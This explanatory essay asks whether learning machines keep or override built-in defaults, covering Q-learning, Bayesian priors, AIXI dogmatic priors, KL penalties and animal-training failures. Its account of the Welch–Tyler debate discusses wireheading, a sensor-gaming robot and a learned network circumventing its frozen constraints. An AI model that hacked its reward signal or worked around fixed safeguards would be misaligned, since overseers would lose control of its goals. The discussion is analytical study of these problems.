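# Hard-coded and learned behaviour in machines: does a learner override its built-in defaults?

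## The dispute and the terms it needs

Programmers can build a response into a machine before it starts work, or the machine can learn one from experience. Many machines combine the two, as do animals, which are born with reflexes and preferences and then learn much more. People disagree over what happens when built-in and learned behaviour conflict. Some argue that a behaviour built into a learning machine is only a starting point, which learning erases once the machine finds something better through experience. Others reply that animals keep their instincts while they learn, so machines could too.

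Suppose a small wheeled robot is programmed with one rule, which is to reverse and turn right when its front sensor detects a wall. The robot also learns from reward, which is electric current flowing into its battery. If the only charger in the building hangs on a wall, the rule sends the robot backwards whenever it gets close, and the battery stays empty. Tyler (2009), in *Ben G on reinforcement-learning and the wirehead problem*, started a discussion on the Usenet newsgroup comp.ai.philosophy in which Curt Welch brought up a robot with such a rule, though without the charger. Welch held that learning would override the rule if doing so made things better. That is true of some robots that fit the description and false of others, and telling them apart requires a few terms.

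The robot is a *learner*, an animal or machine that changes its behaviour as a result of experience. *Reward* is the signal of success or failure, and learning adjusts behaviour to increase it. The *policy* is the rule that determines what the learner does in each situation. Researchers write it as π(a|s), the probability of action a in situation s. Backing away from walls is a *fixed behaviour*, a response that a programmer (or, in an animal, evolution) set before learning started. The *default* is what the learner does before experience has changed its behaviour.

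A default need not be anybody's choice. According to *InnateCoder* (2025), agents that use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from reward, typically start with random numbers in the network and have to learn even the most basic skills from scratch. The paper proposes giving the agent a set of skills before it starts acting, in the form of short programs supplied by a large pretrained model. Sensible defaults of this kind can save a lot of trial and error. Welch granted, in discussing his robot, that built-in responses may keep a machine going until it has enough experience to find something better.

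*Exploration* means trying actions that do not currently look best, to find out what they yield. The wall robot needs it because if it reverses every time, it never touches the charger and gathers no experience that could count against the rule. Two days before he brought up the robot, Welch wrote that learning from reward is trial and error, and that a system does not find out how good an action is without trying it, unless it can estimate the value from similar cases. His claim about the robot depends on this condition, though he did not repeat it there. The mathematical results on when an algorithm must give up its default depend on conditions of this sort.

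### Where a fixed behaviour can sit

An older puzzle is how a machine's rules can change at all. Its rules of operation should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so they never change. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) accepted this in the paper that proposed testing machines by whether they can pass for human in conversation. He answered that the rules altered by learning are of "a rather less pretentious kind" and hold only temporarily. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States but didn't explain it. Presumably he meant that ordinary laws change under a constitution that stays the same, although the US Constitution has itself been amended.

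In the simplest learning machine that Turing described, a permanent rule makes events that come shortly before a punishment signal unlikely to recur, and events that lead up to a reward signal more likely to recur. The rule stays fixed while the machine's tendencies change all the time. Whether learning can override the wall robot's built-in behaviour therefore depends largely on whether the programmer made the rule behind it permanent or changeable. A fixed behaviour, or something with the same effect, can be located in four places.

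One place to build in a default is the starting values, the numbers in the robot's network that learning then adjusts. For example, the programmer might train the network to reverse at walls before switching on the reward for charging. Reversing is then a tendency like any other, because the learning procedure doesn't distinguish numbers that came from the programmer from those that came from later learning.

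Engineers can also let learning change the policy but charge for the change. They keep a frozen copy of an earlier policy, the reference policy π_ref, and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the current policy departs from it. This is a *pull toward the default*. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a|s) · log [ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ]

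The sum is over the available actions. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the current policy favours actions to which the reference policy gives low probability. Training then increases the average of reward − β·KL, where the engineer chooses β. The reference policy has no influence when β = 0, but with a large β the robot keeps reversing unless the reward at the charger is very high.

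A third option is a separate controller that learning cannot change. In the robot, this could be a circuit running straight from the front sensor to the motors. Montes-Gonzalez (2026) simulated something close to this in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*. Two small wheeled robots search an arena for a feeding zone. Inside each robot, a selector modelled on the basal ganglia (brain structures that choose between competing movements) gives control to whichever of three channels has the highest priority at that moment. Two of the channels are fixed; one makes the robot wander at random and the other steers it away from the nearest obstacle. The third channel is a neural network.

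Robots that ran on the network alone spent about 59% of their time over the food, while robots that also had the reflexes, at priorities Montes-Gonzalez set by hand, spent 26%. The avoidance channel treated the partner robot as an obstacle when both needed to stand in the same place. More damagingly, the fixed channels took control in about a third of the time steps and interrupted the network's search. In another version, the selector's priorities evolved along with the network. The weight that an obstacle gave to the avoidance channel fell from 0.9 to between 0.53 and 0.79 in all three runs, and time over the food rose to 36%.

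None of this was learning in the sense used here, because a genetic algorithm made the changes over 150 generations and no robot altered its own reflexes during its lifetime. There were also only three runs. But the result shows that a behaviour can be fixed against some processes and not others, which the word "fixed" tends to hide. The steering rule inside the avoidance channel stayed exactly as written, yet it lost influence because the genetic algorithm could change the selector.

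The fourth place is the reward. A *fixed reward* is a built-in standard of what counts as good or bad, which guides learning but is not learned. The programmer could leave out the rule about walls and make every collision register as bad. No action would be built in, so the robot would have to discover that reversing helps.

Every learner needs at least one standard of this kind. Learning changes behaviour, and something has to determine which changes count as improvements. If the learner acquired this standard by learning too, a further standard must have guided that learning, and the same question arises about the further one. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, conclude that at least one such standard cannot be learned, because otherwise the regress would be infinite. They call the mechanism that applies it in an animal a "motivation system". They also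 stress that pleasure and pain are not objective features of the physical environment, so animals had to evolve the tendency to feel pleasure in conditions that help them reproduce and pain in conditions that do not.

The argument looks sound, but it establishes less than a defender of instincts might hope. It supports the existence of one unlearned standard but doesn't specify its content, which could be as crude as "collisions are bad". It does not support the existence of fixed actions. It also leaves open whether damage, an engineer or the learner's own tampering could later alter the standard.

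### What can become of it

Suppose that the wall robot has by now had plenty of experience with its charger. Its rule can have met one of four fates.

| Outcome | State of the rule | What the robot does at the charger | What a further test would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Gone from the system | Drives up and docks | With the charger dead, the robot keeps running into walls until it learns to reverse all over again |
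| Suppressed | Intact, but something learned blocks it | Drives up and docks | When the block weakens, reversing returns without new training |
| Bypassed | Intact and unblocked, but learned behaviour prevents the situation that triggers it | Docks tail first, so that the front sensor never faces the wall | Turn the robot to face a wall and it reverses at once |
| Retained | Intact and still in charge | Reverses and goes without current, although docking would earn more | The rule goes on winning after the robot has experienced the charger's reward |

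The first three robots are hard to tell apart just by watching, since each sits on its charger. To distinguish them, someone has to cut the reward, change the situation or open up the machine. Welch conflated two of the outcomes when he wrote that learning would override the hard-coded response, "in effect erasing the behavior from the machine". An overridden response is still in the machine and may come back if the charger breaks.

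Where a built-in behaviour is stored limits what learning can do to it. Learning can erase a tendency stored in the starting values. If the behaviour comes from a separate circuit that learning has no access to, the circuit remains, though the learner may learn to override its output or avoid whatever triggers it. When training pulls the learner toward a reference policy, the frozen copy of that policy survives however much the working copy changes. If the pull is strong, a robot may keep reversing without having failed to learn. The behaviour still counts as retained in this case, even though the robot collects less reward than it could, because it is maximising reward minus the penalty, which is the quantity it is trained on.

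### The exchange between Welch and Tyler

The newsgroup discussion began on 28 May 2009, when Tyler responded to a blog essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel about wireheading, in which a system stimulates its own reward signal directly instead of doing the work that normally earns the reward. Tyler thought that a machine could avoid this if it saw its goal as something in the outside world, such as collecting gold. Welch thought that any reward learner clever enough to understand its own construction would stimulate the signal directly. They were soon arguing about how much of a learning machine anyone can make permanent.

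Welch never set out his case in order. Put together from three days of posts, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence is the power to learn, that is, to change behaviour so as to collect more reward.
2. To choose between actions, a learner has to compare them on a single scale of worth, so one reward signal ends up governing everything it does.
3. Only very simple things can serve as fixed rewards, because a fixed detector has to recognise them: pressure, heat, a flat battery.
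4. The learner acquires everything above that level, including its beliefs and what it would describe as its goals, and it drops these when something else earns more.
5. A response that a programmer writes in directly fares no better, because learning overrides it whenever that pays.
6. Switching learning off would protect the response, but only by taking away some of the intelligence.

He therefore argued that a machine cannot have both high intelligence and hard-wired instincts. "You can't have it both ways", he wrote on 30 May. He thought engineers could build a machine with a reliable instinct against wireheading, but it would be as dumb as a cow.

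The dispute depends heavily on the definition of intelligence. Tyler called the definition odd, and he had a point. If intelligence is simply the capacity to change, any fixed part reduces it by definition, however capable the machine is in practice. He also objected to the single scale of worth, saying that animals have several reward signals and that spinal reflexes produce action without involving the brain. Welch replied that two signals cannot steer one muscle unless something first combines them, and that separate signals can only govern separate decisions. A body run entirely by separate signals would have limbs pursuing different goals. That is a good reason to have a brain, but it is no argument against leaving a few decisions to a local circuit, which is all a reflex requires.

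Welch's point about detectors is harder to answer. To reward a robot for finding gold, someone has to build a gold detector. If the detector does not learn, it will keep making any mistakes its builder failed to foresee. It may miss gold dust because the builder tested it on nuggets, or reward the robot for finding fool's gold. The problem would be far worse with a built-in reward for not harming humans, since nobody can list every kind of harm in advance.

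Welch thought that simple rewards could produce complex behaviour. In a thought experiment, he imagined a robot that starts out twitching at random on a table, with sensors that register impacts, strain and damp as bad and a charging battery as good. People plug it in when it runs down. It comes to value the sight of the charger, then the cord, then the people. Each of these learned values trains further behaviour, until the robot follows people about and makes noises to get their help without being programmed to. Welch added that the robot would need a better perception system than any he had seen in a real machine.

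The wall robot belongs to the fifth step, where the argument has a gap. Learning can override a response only if it has final control of the motors. It does in a robot whose rule is stored in the starting values, but it may not in a robot whose rule is a separate circuit, and Welch did not say which kind he meant. He did point out another way to produce the same behaviour. If the builder rewards the robot each time it reverses at a wall, the robot will learn to reverse, and to an observer this will look like an instinct. The robot will keep reversing until some other action earns more reward.

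Tyler replied within hours that human reflexes are a counterexample to the idea that a learner cannot have some behaviours fixed and others free, since "nature has managed it". His other example was the sex drive, which he took to be mostly inborn. It appears at puberty, so it can hardly be a stopgap for an infant that has not yet learned anything. He thought its purpose was to keep adult behaviour on track in an environment that may be manipulative. He also imagined a robot with a hand-written subroutine, a simple form of separate controller, that makes it refuse a pleasure-giving pill whenever anyone offers it one.

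Tyler also suggested fixing one of the machine's beliefs. A *prior* is the probability given to a hypothesis before any evidence arrives. A learner that updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability, can never become less certain of a hypothesis whose prior is exactly 1. Tyler argued that a machine with a prior of 1 that its purpose is to collect gold would therefore keep that belief, however much it examined its own circuits.

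The knee jerk shows that fixed and learned behaviour can exist in the same body, but not that fixed behaviour can be complicated. Welch reasonably asked whether it had anything important to do with AI. The unshakeable belief would matter much more, but Tyler had no method for writing "collect gold" into a network that spreads its knowledge over all its connections. He called this an implementation problem, possibly a tricky one, whereas Welch thought the whole dispute was about implementation.

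Both men softened their positions. As early as 29 May, Welch suggested that it might be possible to condition a machine to hold certain beliefs and then lock them in by turning off learning in parts of its network. Two days later he suggested that engineers might freeze a million of a network's 100 billion adjustable weights. No person could tell by inspection which million to choose, but automated testing might identify them. He now wrote that "you clearly can" fix some behaviours and leave others free. The open question for him was whether one could fix something as abstract as not wanting to wirehead and still have a machine that learns enough to be useful.

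He had two worries about freezing part of a network. The first was that behaviours share weights, so freezing one partly freezes many others. In the extreme case, the network would resemble a patient who can no longer form long-term memories, who talks intelligently but ten minutes later has no idea whom he was talking to. He also worried that the free part of the network would find a way around the frozen part. If engineers fixed the right arm's habit of waving at people but let the left arm go on learning, the left arm might put a handcuff on the right one. The waving habit would then be intact but useless, much like a rule that the learner has bypassed, except that here the people still appear and the handcuff stops the wave.

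Tyler agreed that instinct makes a machine somewhat less intelligent, but he thought this was worth accepting for machines that start with the right goals instead of having to learn them tediously. Neither man claimed to have a proof. The dispute had begun with the claim that instinct and intelligence were incompatible, but by then it was about how much of a machine one can make unchangeable before it stops being useful.

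### Fixed actions and fixed goals

Part of the dispute between Welch and Tyler was over the meaning of "instinct". When they returned to the subject on 9 and 10 June, Welch explained that he meant inborn behaviour that learning cannot change. He did not count human sexual behaviour, because people have to learn it and only the motivation behind it is inborn. Tyler used "instinctual" for whatever comes from nature rather than nurture, and he included sex, talking, eating and walking. Welch replied that by this definition everything people do is an instinct, since all of it goes back to inborn drives.

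Biologists had a similar argument decades earlier. Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* recounts a 1953 objection by the psychologist Daniel Lehrman that when scientists find a behaviour has one property they associate with instinct, such as developing in the same way whatever the environment, they wrongly infer that it has the others. Dhein defends such inferences as useful hypotheses, provided that someone tests them. Lehrman's warning also applies to the wall robot, because the fact that a programmer put the rule there is no evidence of whether it will last.

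Dhein also describes a theory that separates what Welch and Tyler kept mixing up. In 1918 the American animal psychologist Wallace Craig proposed that instincts contain appetites and aversions. An appetite keeps the animal agitated until a specific stimulus arrives, and an aversion does so until a specific stimulus goes away. Learning can shape what the animal does in the meantime and make it more effective, so on this account instinct and learning don't compete. The robot's need for current would be the appetite, and the robot could learn the route to the charger.

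This distinction resolves much of the disagreement, because Welch was talking mostly about fixed actions and Tyler mostly about fixed goals. Welch accepted that goals are fixed at the bottom level. He called maximising reward a very fixed goal, and he listed hunger and bodily pain among the things that do not change. Tyler proposed fixing the goals and letting the learner work out the rest. He distinguished "ultimate" values, which can stay the same for life, from "proximate" ones, which have to be able to change. Both positions are consistent with a robot that loses its habit of reversing but still seeks electric current.

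Welch and Tyler did differ over how abstract a fixed goal can be. Welch described a machine that is meant to seek darkness but is actually built to seek a low reading from its light sensor. If it finds a way to get that reading in full sunshine, it has achieved its goal. Tyler answered that a person who wants to avoid sunburn does not put on a blindfold and lie in the sun, because the person understands that the goal concerns skin and not eyesight. But the person had to learn what sunburn is. A goal of that kind has to be connected to the learner's picture of the world, which does not exist when the builder fixes the goal and keeps changing afterwards. Proposals to give advanced AI built-in instincts, such as those of Bill Hibbard, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, face the same difficulty.

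## When a learning algorithm is guaranteed to drop its default

Welch's claim that learning overrides a built-in response is a theorem for one kind of learner, the Q-learning algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in a 1989 thesis. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the algorithm's estimates of what each action is worth become correct in the long run, whatever values they start from. A programmer who builds in a default by choosing the starting values can therefore expect experience to override it eventually. The proof depends on certain conditions, however, and a default can survive when one of them fails.

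### What Q-learning guarantees

A Q-learner keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. The number estimates how much reward the learner will collect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. After every action the learner corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) ]

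Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation the learner is now in, and the "max" term is the highest entry for that situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The step size α sets how far the entry moves. If α is 0.1, the new entry is 90% old estimate and 10% new evidence.

A programmer could give the wall robot a high number for reversing at a wall and low numbers for every other action there. If the robot picks the action with the highest number, it would reverse at walls from its first day.

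The theorem covers a finite number of situations and actions, with bounded rewards. The learner must try every action in every situation infinitely often. For each entry, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with the series 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... The entries then converge to the true values with probability 1. Watkins and Dayan admit that endless trials are a strong requirement, but add that no method could guarantee the best policy without them when rewards and outcomes are partly random.

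Their proof shows what happens to the starting values. They imagine writing each of the learner's experiences on a card and stacking the cards in order, with the starting values on the bottom card. To value an action in some situation, a player works down from the top until a card matches both the action and the situation, then tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability α. If it lands heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the situation that followed, and continues with the cards underneath. If it lands tails, the player throws the card away and looks for the next match. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting value and stops.

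The entries in the Q-table are exactly the best possible scores in this game. As the deck grows, the chance of reaching the bottom within any given number of moves shrinks towards zero, and discounting means that anything that happens after many moves adds almost nothing to the score. The starting values therefore stop affecting the result, even though they remain at the bottom of the deck.

The guarantee covers the learner's estimates, not its behaviour. Singh and colleagues describe Q-learning as "off-policy", meaning that it can update its estimates using actions other than the ones it takes, so exploration can be separated from control. A robot could learn that docking is best while some other mechanism steers it. It abandons the default only if it also acts on what it has learned. Even then, it will still reverse now and then if it keeps exploring at random.

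A more serious limit is that the theorem assumes the learner stores its values in a look-up table. Watkins had shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the values are stored in another way. Most modern learners use neural networks, and Meyn notes that after four decades of research there is still little theory giving conditions under which such approximate versions converge. In a table, a default changes only in situations the learner visits, but a network shares weights across situations, so training in one can also change the default in another that the learner has never visited. The theorem therefore strongly supports the claim that a learner overrides its defaults in small, fully explored environments, but gives it much weaker support elsewhere.

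### Too little exploration

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions in a single situation. The default, A, always gives a reward of 1, and B always gives 2. No choice affects later ones, so the term for future reward drops out. A's entry starts at its correct value of 1, and B's starts at 0.

A learner that always takes the action with the higher entry picks A, receives 1, leaves A's entry unchanged and picks A again. It keeps this default forever, even though B would earn twice as much, because nothing it experiences can change B's entry.

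Suppose the learner is now made to try B twice, with a step size of 0.5. The first trial raises B's entry to 1.0, which ties with A, and the second raises it to 1.5. From then on the learner chooses B on its own. A much lower starting value would not delay this for long, because each trial halves the remaining error. If B's entry started at −1,000, it would pass 1 on the tenth trial. The programmer could also have started B's entry too high, at 3. The learner would then pick B immediately and keep choosing it as the entry fell towards 2.

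A constant step of 0.5 breaks the condition on squares. This is harmless here because B gives the same reward every time, but with random rewards the entry would keep fluctuating. Breaking the other condition can protect a default. Suppose the step sizes for B are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to less than 1. B's entry keeps rising but levels off below 1, so the learner could try B a million times and still rate A higher. An engineer who shrinks the steps quickly to make training settle down may preserve part of the default by accident. This is a gradual version of Welch's suggestion that one could lock in a belief by turning learning off.

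A chain of learners can get stuck in the same way as one. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) describes people who arrive one at a time, choose between two actions with fixed but unknown rewards, and tell everyone after them what they got. The first person takes the action with the higher expected reward. If its actual reward exceeds the other's expected reward, everyone afterwards takes it too, and nobody discovers whether the other was better. Anyone who tried the other action would risk a lower reward, and only later people would benefit from the information. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) finds that even when each person chooses several times and can benefit from what they discover, learning still fails with positive probability in every instance of the problem, for any fixed number of choices per person.

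Even a single learner that plans ahead, and so can count the future benefit of finding out about B, is not guaranteed to find the better option. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. The seller learns about a price only by charging it, as a gambler facing two slot machines learns about each only by playing it. Rothschild found that even with the best possible plan of experiments, the seller is not certain to learn the truth and may settle on the worse price for good.

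The reason is that exploring risks reward now for possible gains later, when rewards count for less. Suppose A still gives a certain reward of 1, but the learner believes that B always gives 2 with probability p and always gives 0 otherwise. One trial would show which, losing the learner 1 if B is bad and gaining it 1 on that choice and every later one if B is good. At γ = 0.9 that gain is worth 10 in total, so trying B makes sense only if p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A learner that puts p at 5% is therefore right, given its beliefs, to keep choosing A, even if B is in fact good. At γ = 0.99 the gain is worth 100, the threshold drops to about 1%, and the same learner tries B at once.

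When rewards are random, a learner can also try the better action, have a run of bad luck with it and sensibly give up. Welch's inference that a learner will switch if another action has a higher average reward can therefore fail even for a learner that makes no mistakes. The inference is more reliable for patient learners than for impatient ones.

### A default left over in rare situations

The exploration problem can arise in large simulations even when nobody designs them to produce it. In *Optimal foraging strategies can be learned*, Muñoz-Gil, López-Incera and colleagues (2023) simulated a walker that searches a plane for scattered targets and gets a reward for each one it finds. After each small step, it either continues straight or turns in a random direction. It perceives only the number of steps since it last turned or found a target. It learns by projective simulation, an algorithm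 that stores an adjustable weight for each action at each step count.

The walkers began with a 1% chance of turning at every count. Training ran for 12,000 episodes of 20,000 steps each, and by the end most groups of walkers matched or beat the best search rules that the researchers had taken from earlier work. The paper compares the learned policy with its starting values in detail for one environment. There, training had substantially changed the chance of turning at counts up to about 100, but far above 100 it was still 1%. Straight runs of that length were so rare that the walker had gathered almost no evidence about when to end one, and that the leftover default made little difference to how well it searched.

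The researchers started at 1% because the default determined which situations the walker learned about. In a separate run, a walker began with an even chance of turning or going on. To reach a count of 20, it had to go on 19 times in a row, which at first happens about once in 524,000 attempts. Even after 69,000 episodes, the learned chance of turning approached the starting value of 50% as the count rose, and the walker was taking no runs longer than 40 steps. The researchers changed the default instead of extending the training. With a 1% chance of turning, about 83% of runs would reach 20 if no target interrupted them.

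The algorithm also has a built-in drift towards the default. In the main experiments, each weight moves 1/100,000 of the way back to its starting value at every step. Without fresh rewards, half of what the walker had learned at a given count would fade in about 69,000 steps, or three and a half episodes. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues attribute the leftover values at high counts to limited training, not this drift. Still, because of the drift, the system keeps its starting weights permanently. Where learning has changed the walker's behaviour, the default is closer to suppressed than erased, since it would return if the rewards stopped.

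### Very strong beliefs

A Bayesian learner works with probabilities of hypotheses instead of a table of values, and its default is whatever looks best under its prior. Let the prior probability that A is the better action be 0.999. Suppose that every observation is twice as likely if B is better. Bayes' rule then halves the odds in favour of A each time:

odds after the observation = odds before it × ½

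The odds start at 999 to 1 in favour of A and fall to almost 2 to 1 after nine observations. After ten, the probability that A is better is 49.4%, so the learner switches to B. A stronger prior only delays the switch. If the learner had started with a one-in-a-trillion chance that B was better, it would have switched after 40 observations.

If the prior is exactly 1, the odds are infinite and stay infinite when halved, so no amount of evidence has any effect. This is why Tyler's belief about collecting gold was unshakeable. Even with a prior of 0.999999999999, a learner drops the belief after a few dozen observations.

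These calculations assume that the learner keeps receiving evidence. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) shows how a learner's own choices can prevent this. The seller in the paper knows that one of two demand models is true. In one example, the chance of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p under one model and 0.8 − 0.3p under the other. At a price of 1, both models give a 50% chance, so a seller who charges 1 learns nothing from the results about which model is true.

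A seller could easily get stuck at a price of 1. One who gives the second model a probability of two thirds, and sets the price that maximises expected revenue from the next customer, will charge exactly 1. The belief then stays at two thirds, so the price stays at 1 for every later customer, although it is too high if the first model is true and too low if the second is. This belief is far from certainty, yet it is as permanent as Tyler's prior of 1. Harrison and colleagues found two modified policies that avoid this problem. With either of them, the seller's expected total loss, compared with a seller who knows the true model, stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

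### A perfect reward-maximiser that keeps its default

The same effect can keep a much more powerful learner on any policy its builder chooses. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each one a prior probability above zero. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and always takes the action with the highest expected total of discounted future reward. No computer can carry out this calculation, so AIXI cannot be built. But it comes close to the machine Welch had in mind, because it has a single reward signal and no part of it is protected from learning.

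Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any computable policy π, a suitable prior, which they call a "dogmatic prior", makes AIXI follow π for as long as the reward it expects from π stays above a threshold ε. Rewards and values both range from 0 to 1.

1. Start with an ordinary prior for AIXI, which yields a prediction ξ of what will happen after any series of actions.
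2. Invent an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there for ever. Leike and Hutter call this permanent state "hell".
3. Mix the two, giving ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. As shares of the total, these are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

While the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture make the same predictions, so no observation can lower ν's share, which stays at 1/(1 + ε). Departing from π is worth nothing if ν is true and at most 1 if it is false, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is worth more than ε by assumption, so it is always the better choice.

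With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that departures lead to hell, and it will keep to a policy that yields 2% of the maximum reward even when another would yield all of it. A weaker belief is enough if the default's reward is reasonably high. If the earlier example is rescaled so that A yields 0.5 and B yields 1, an agent with ε = 0.4 assigns hell a probability of 71%. Departing from A is then worth at most 0.29, so the agent takes A for ever.

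Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third digit right, an agent with the matching dogmatic prior will average one third per digit indefinitely, while guessing by coin toss would average a half. The agent's estimate of what its own policy earns converges to the truth, but it doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes.

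This refutes the general claim that a sufficiently intelligent reward-maximiser must override its defaults whenever that pays. The default lasts because the agent, given its beliefs, expects to lose heavily by testing it, even though the builder has not protected any action from learning or set any probability to 1. If the expected reward from π falls below the threshold, the guarantee no longer holds, and the agent may abandon π because it has little to lose.

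The theorem shows much less about learners that people can build. It establishes that a bad prior exists, and Leike and Hutter constructed that prior for the purpose. They say it should count as unnatural, although they had no satisfactory definition of a natural prior. Rejecting any prior that takes a long program to describe in terms of a standard one would not reliably exclude the dogmatic prior, which needs little more than a description of π and ε. The result would also depend on which prior is taken as standard. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), later adapted the proof to a different set of environments by pairing each environment with another that behaves the same while the learner follows π but punishes every departure from it.

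The result does not hold for a Bayesian agent that cares only about the next reward, because a threat about the future cannot deter it. It also fails for agents with a sufficiently long view in worlds where no mistake is permanent, because they can always get back to where they were, so such worlds contain no hell. An ordinary Q-learner that sometimes acts at random would sooner or later take the forbidden action and record the outcome in its table.

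Adding exploration to AIXI also helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that gives hell a probability of 71% would soon draw a hypothesis without hell, depart from π and find out whether hell follows. But exploration is dangerous in worlds that contain traps. Leike and Hutter point out that one exploring version of AIXI has to take actions even when it assigns a very high probability to their being extremely damaging or dangerous. An untested default is useful if it keeps the agent from trying something like stepping off a roof.

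### A penalty for departing from the default

The remaining way to preserve a default is the KL penalty, which pulls the learner toward a reference policy. Game programs use it to stay close to human play, and chatbot developers use it to keep a model near its earlier behaviour. The best policy under the penalty has an exact formula, which takes a few lines to derive. For one situation, the quantity to maximise is

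J(π) = Σₐ π(a) · r(a) − β · Σₐ π(a) · log [ π(a) / π_ref(a) ]

Since r(a) equals β · log exp(r(a)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = β · Σₐ π(a) · log [ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / π(a) ]

Now define a new policy π\* that is proportional to the numerator:

π\*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) over all actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π\* gives

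J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best policy, and it gives each action its default probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out this derivation for whole sequences of actions, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for maximising under a constraint. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and finds that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

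This example uses A and B again, with a reward 1 higher for B than for A. The reference policy chooses A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. The table shows how often the best policy chooses B.

| β | Factor by which reward multiplies B's odds | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60.0% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

With the same default and the same reward for departing from it, the default can either dominate the learner's behaviour or nearly vanish, depending on β, a number the engineer picks. At β = 1, the learner collects an average reward of 1.03 when 2 is available. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) makes a related point about learners that do not know the rewards in advance. Even if such a learner's shortfall on the penalised objective grows very slowly, it may still earn less plain reward than it could.

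Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without the KL penalty, the optimal policy for a language model is to produce only the single highest-scoring text. Better exploration would not prevent this, since that policy maximises reward. They regard the collapse as a defect because users want varied and fluent text. They interpret the reference policy as a Bayesian prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence.

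More training does not weaken the penalty the way more evidence weakens a prior. A Bayesian learner's evidence accumulates, so ten observations overcame a prior of 0.999. With the penalty, the reward enters the formula only once, so more training brings the policy closer to π\* without moving π\* itself. At β = 1, the share of B stays at 2.7% however long training goes on, provided the engineer keeps the original policy as the reference. If the engineer keeps replacing the reference with the newly trained policy, each round multiplies B's odds by 2.7 again, and B has 60% of the choices after five rounds if every round reaches its optimum.

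If the reference policy gives B a probability of exactly zero, B's share is zero at every positive β, because zero times any factor is zero. This is the counterpart of a prior of 1. Very small probabilities do not have the same effect. If the reference policy chooses B once in a million times, B's share is 2.2% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05. However, the formula gives only the best policy, which a learner still has to find. A learner that starts from this reference policy and learns only from its own choices would take, on average, a million choices to try B for the first time.

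## Trained animals whose instincts beat the reward

Tyler's main answer to Welch was that animals already combine fixed and learned behaviour. His example of human reflexes is a weak test, because a reflex such as the knee jerk rarely does any harm. A stronger test is an animal that has learned how to earn food, has often experienced the better option, and still performs an inborn response that loses the food. Animal trainers and psychologists have described several such cases. In many, learning triggered the inborn response, because the animal produced it only after finding out that food was coming.

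### Coins, capsules and a toy baseball field

Keller and Marian Breland ran a business in Hot Springs, Arkansas, that trained animals for zoos, fairs, shop displays and television. They used operant conditioning, which means giving an animal food after a chosen action so that it performs the action more often. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals from 38 species. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they described cases in which the method failed.

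The pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank several feet away, usually four or five coins for each helping of food. They learned quickly and at first did it neatly. After some weeks or months, one pig after another started dropping the coin on the way, pushing it along the ground with its snout, tossing it in the air and dropping it again. The Brelands suspected the pigs were not hungry enough, but greater hunger only made the behaviour stronger. Eventually a pig took about 10 minutes to move four coins 6 feet and no longer earned enough to eat.

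A raccoon had similar trouble. It quickly learned to pick up a coin but was reluctant to let go of it over the metal box. When the Brelands required two coins, the raccoon rubbed them together and dipped them into the box without releasing them, sometimes for several minutes. The rubbing increased even though it earned no food, so the Brelands gave up on the exhibit.

In another exhibit, chickens pecked plastic capsules off a slide towards the customer. Most learned to do it quickly. But at least 20% began to grab the capsules, drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor, as a chicken might to break open a seed pod or kill a grub. Some of these birds dragged in more than half of their capsules, though they never got food for it. This rarely happened until the capsules began to roll down the slide towards the bird.

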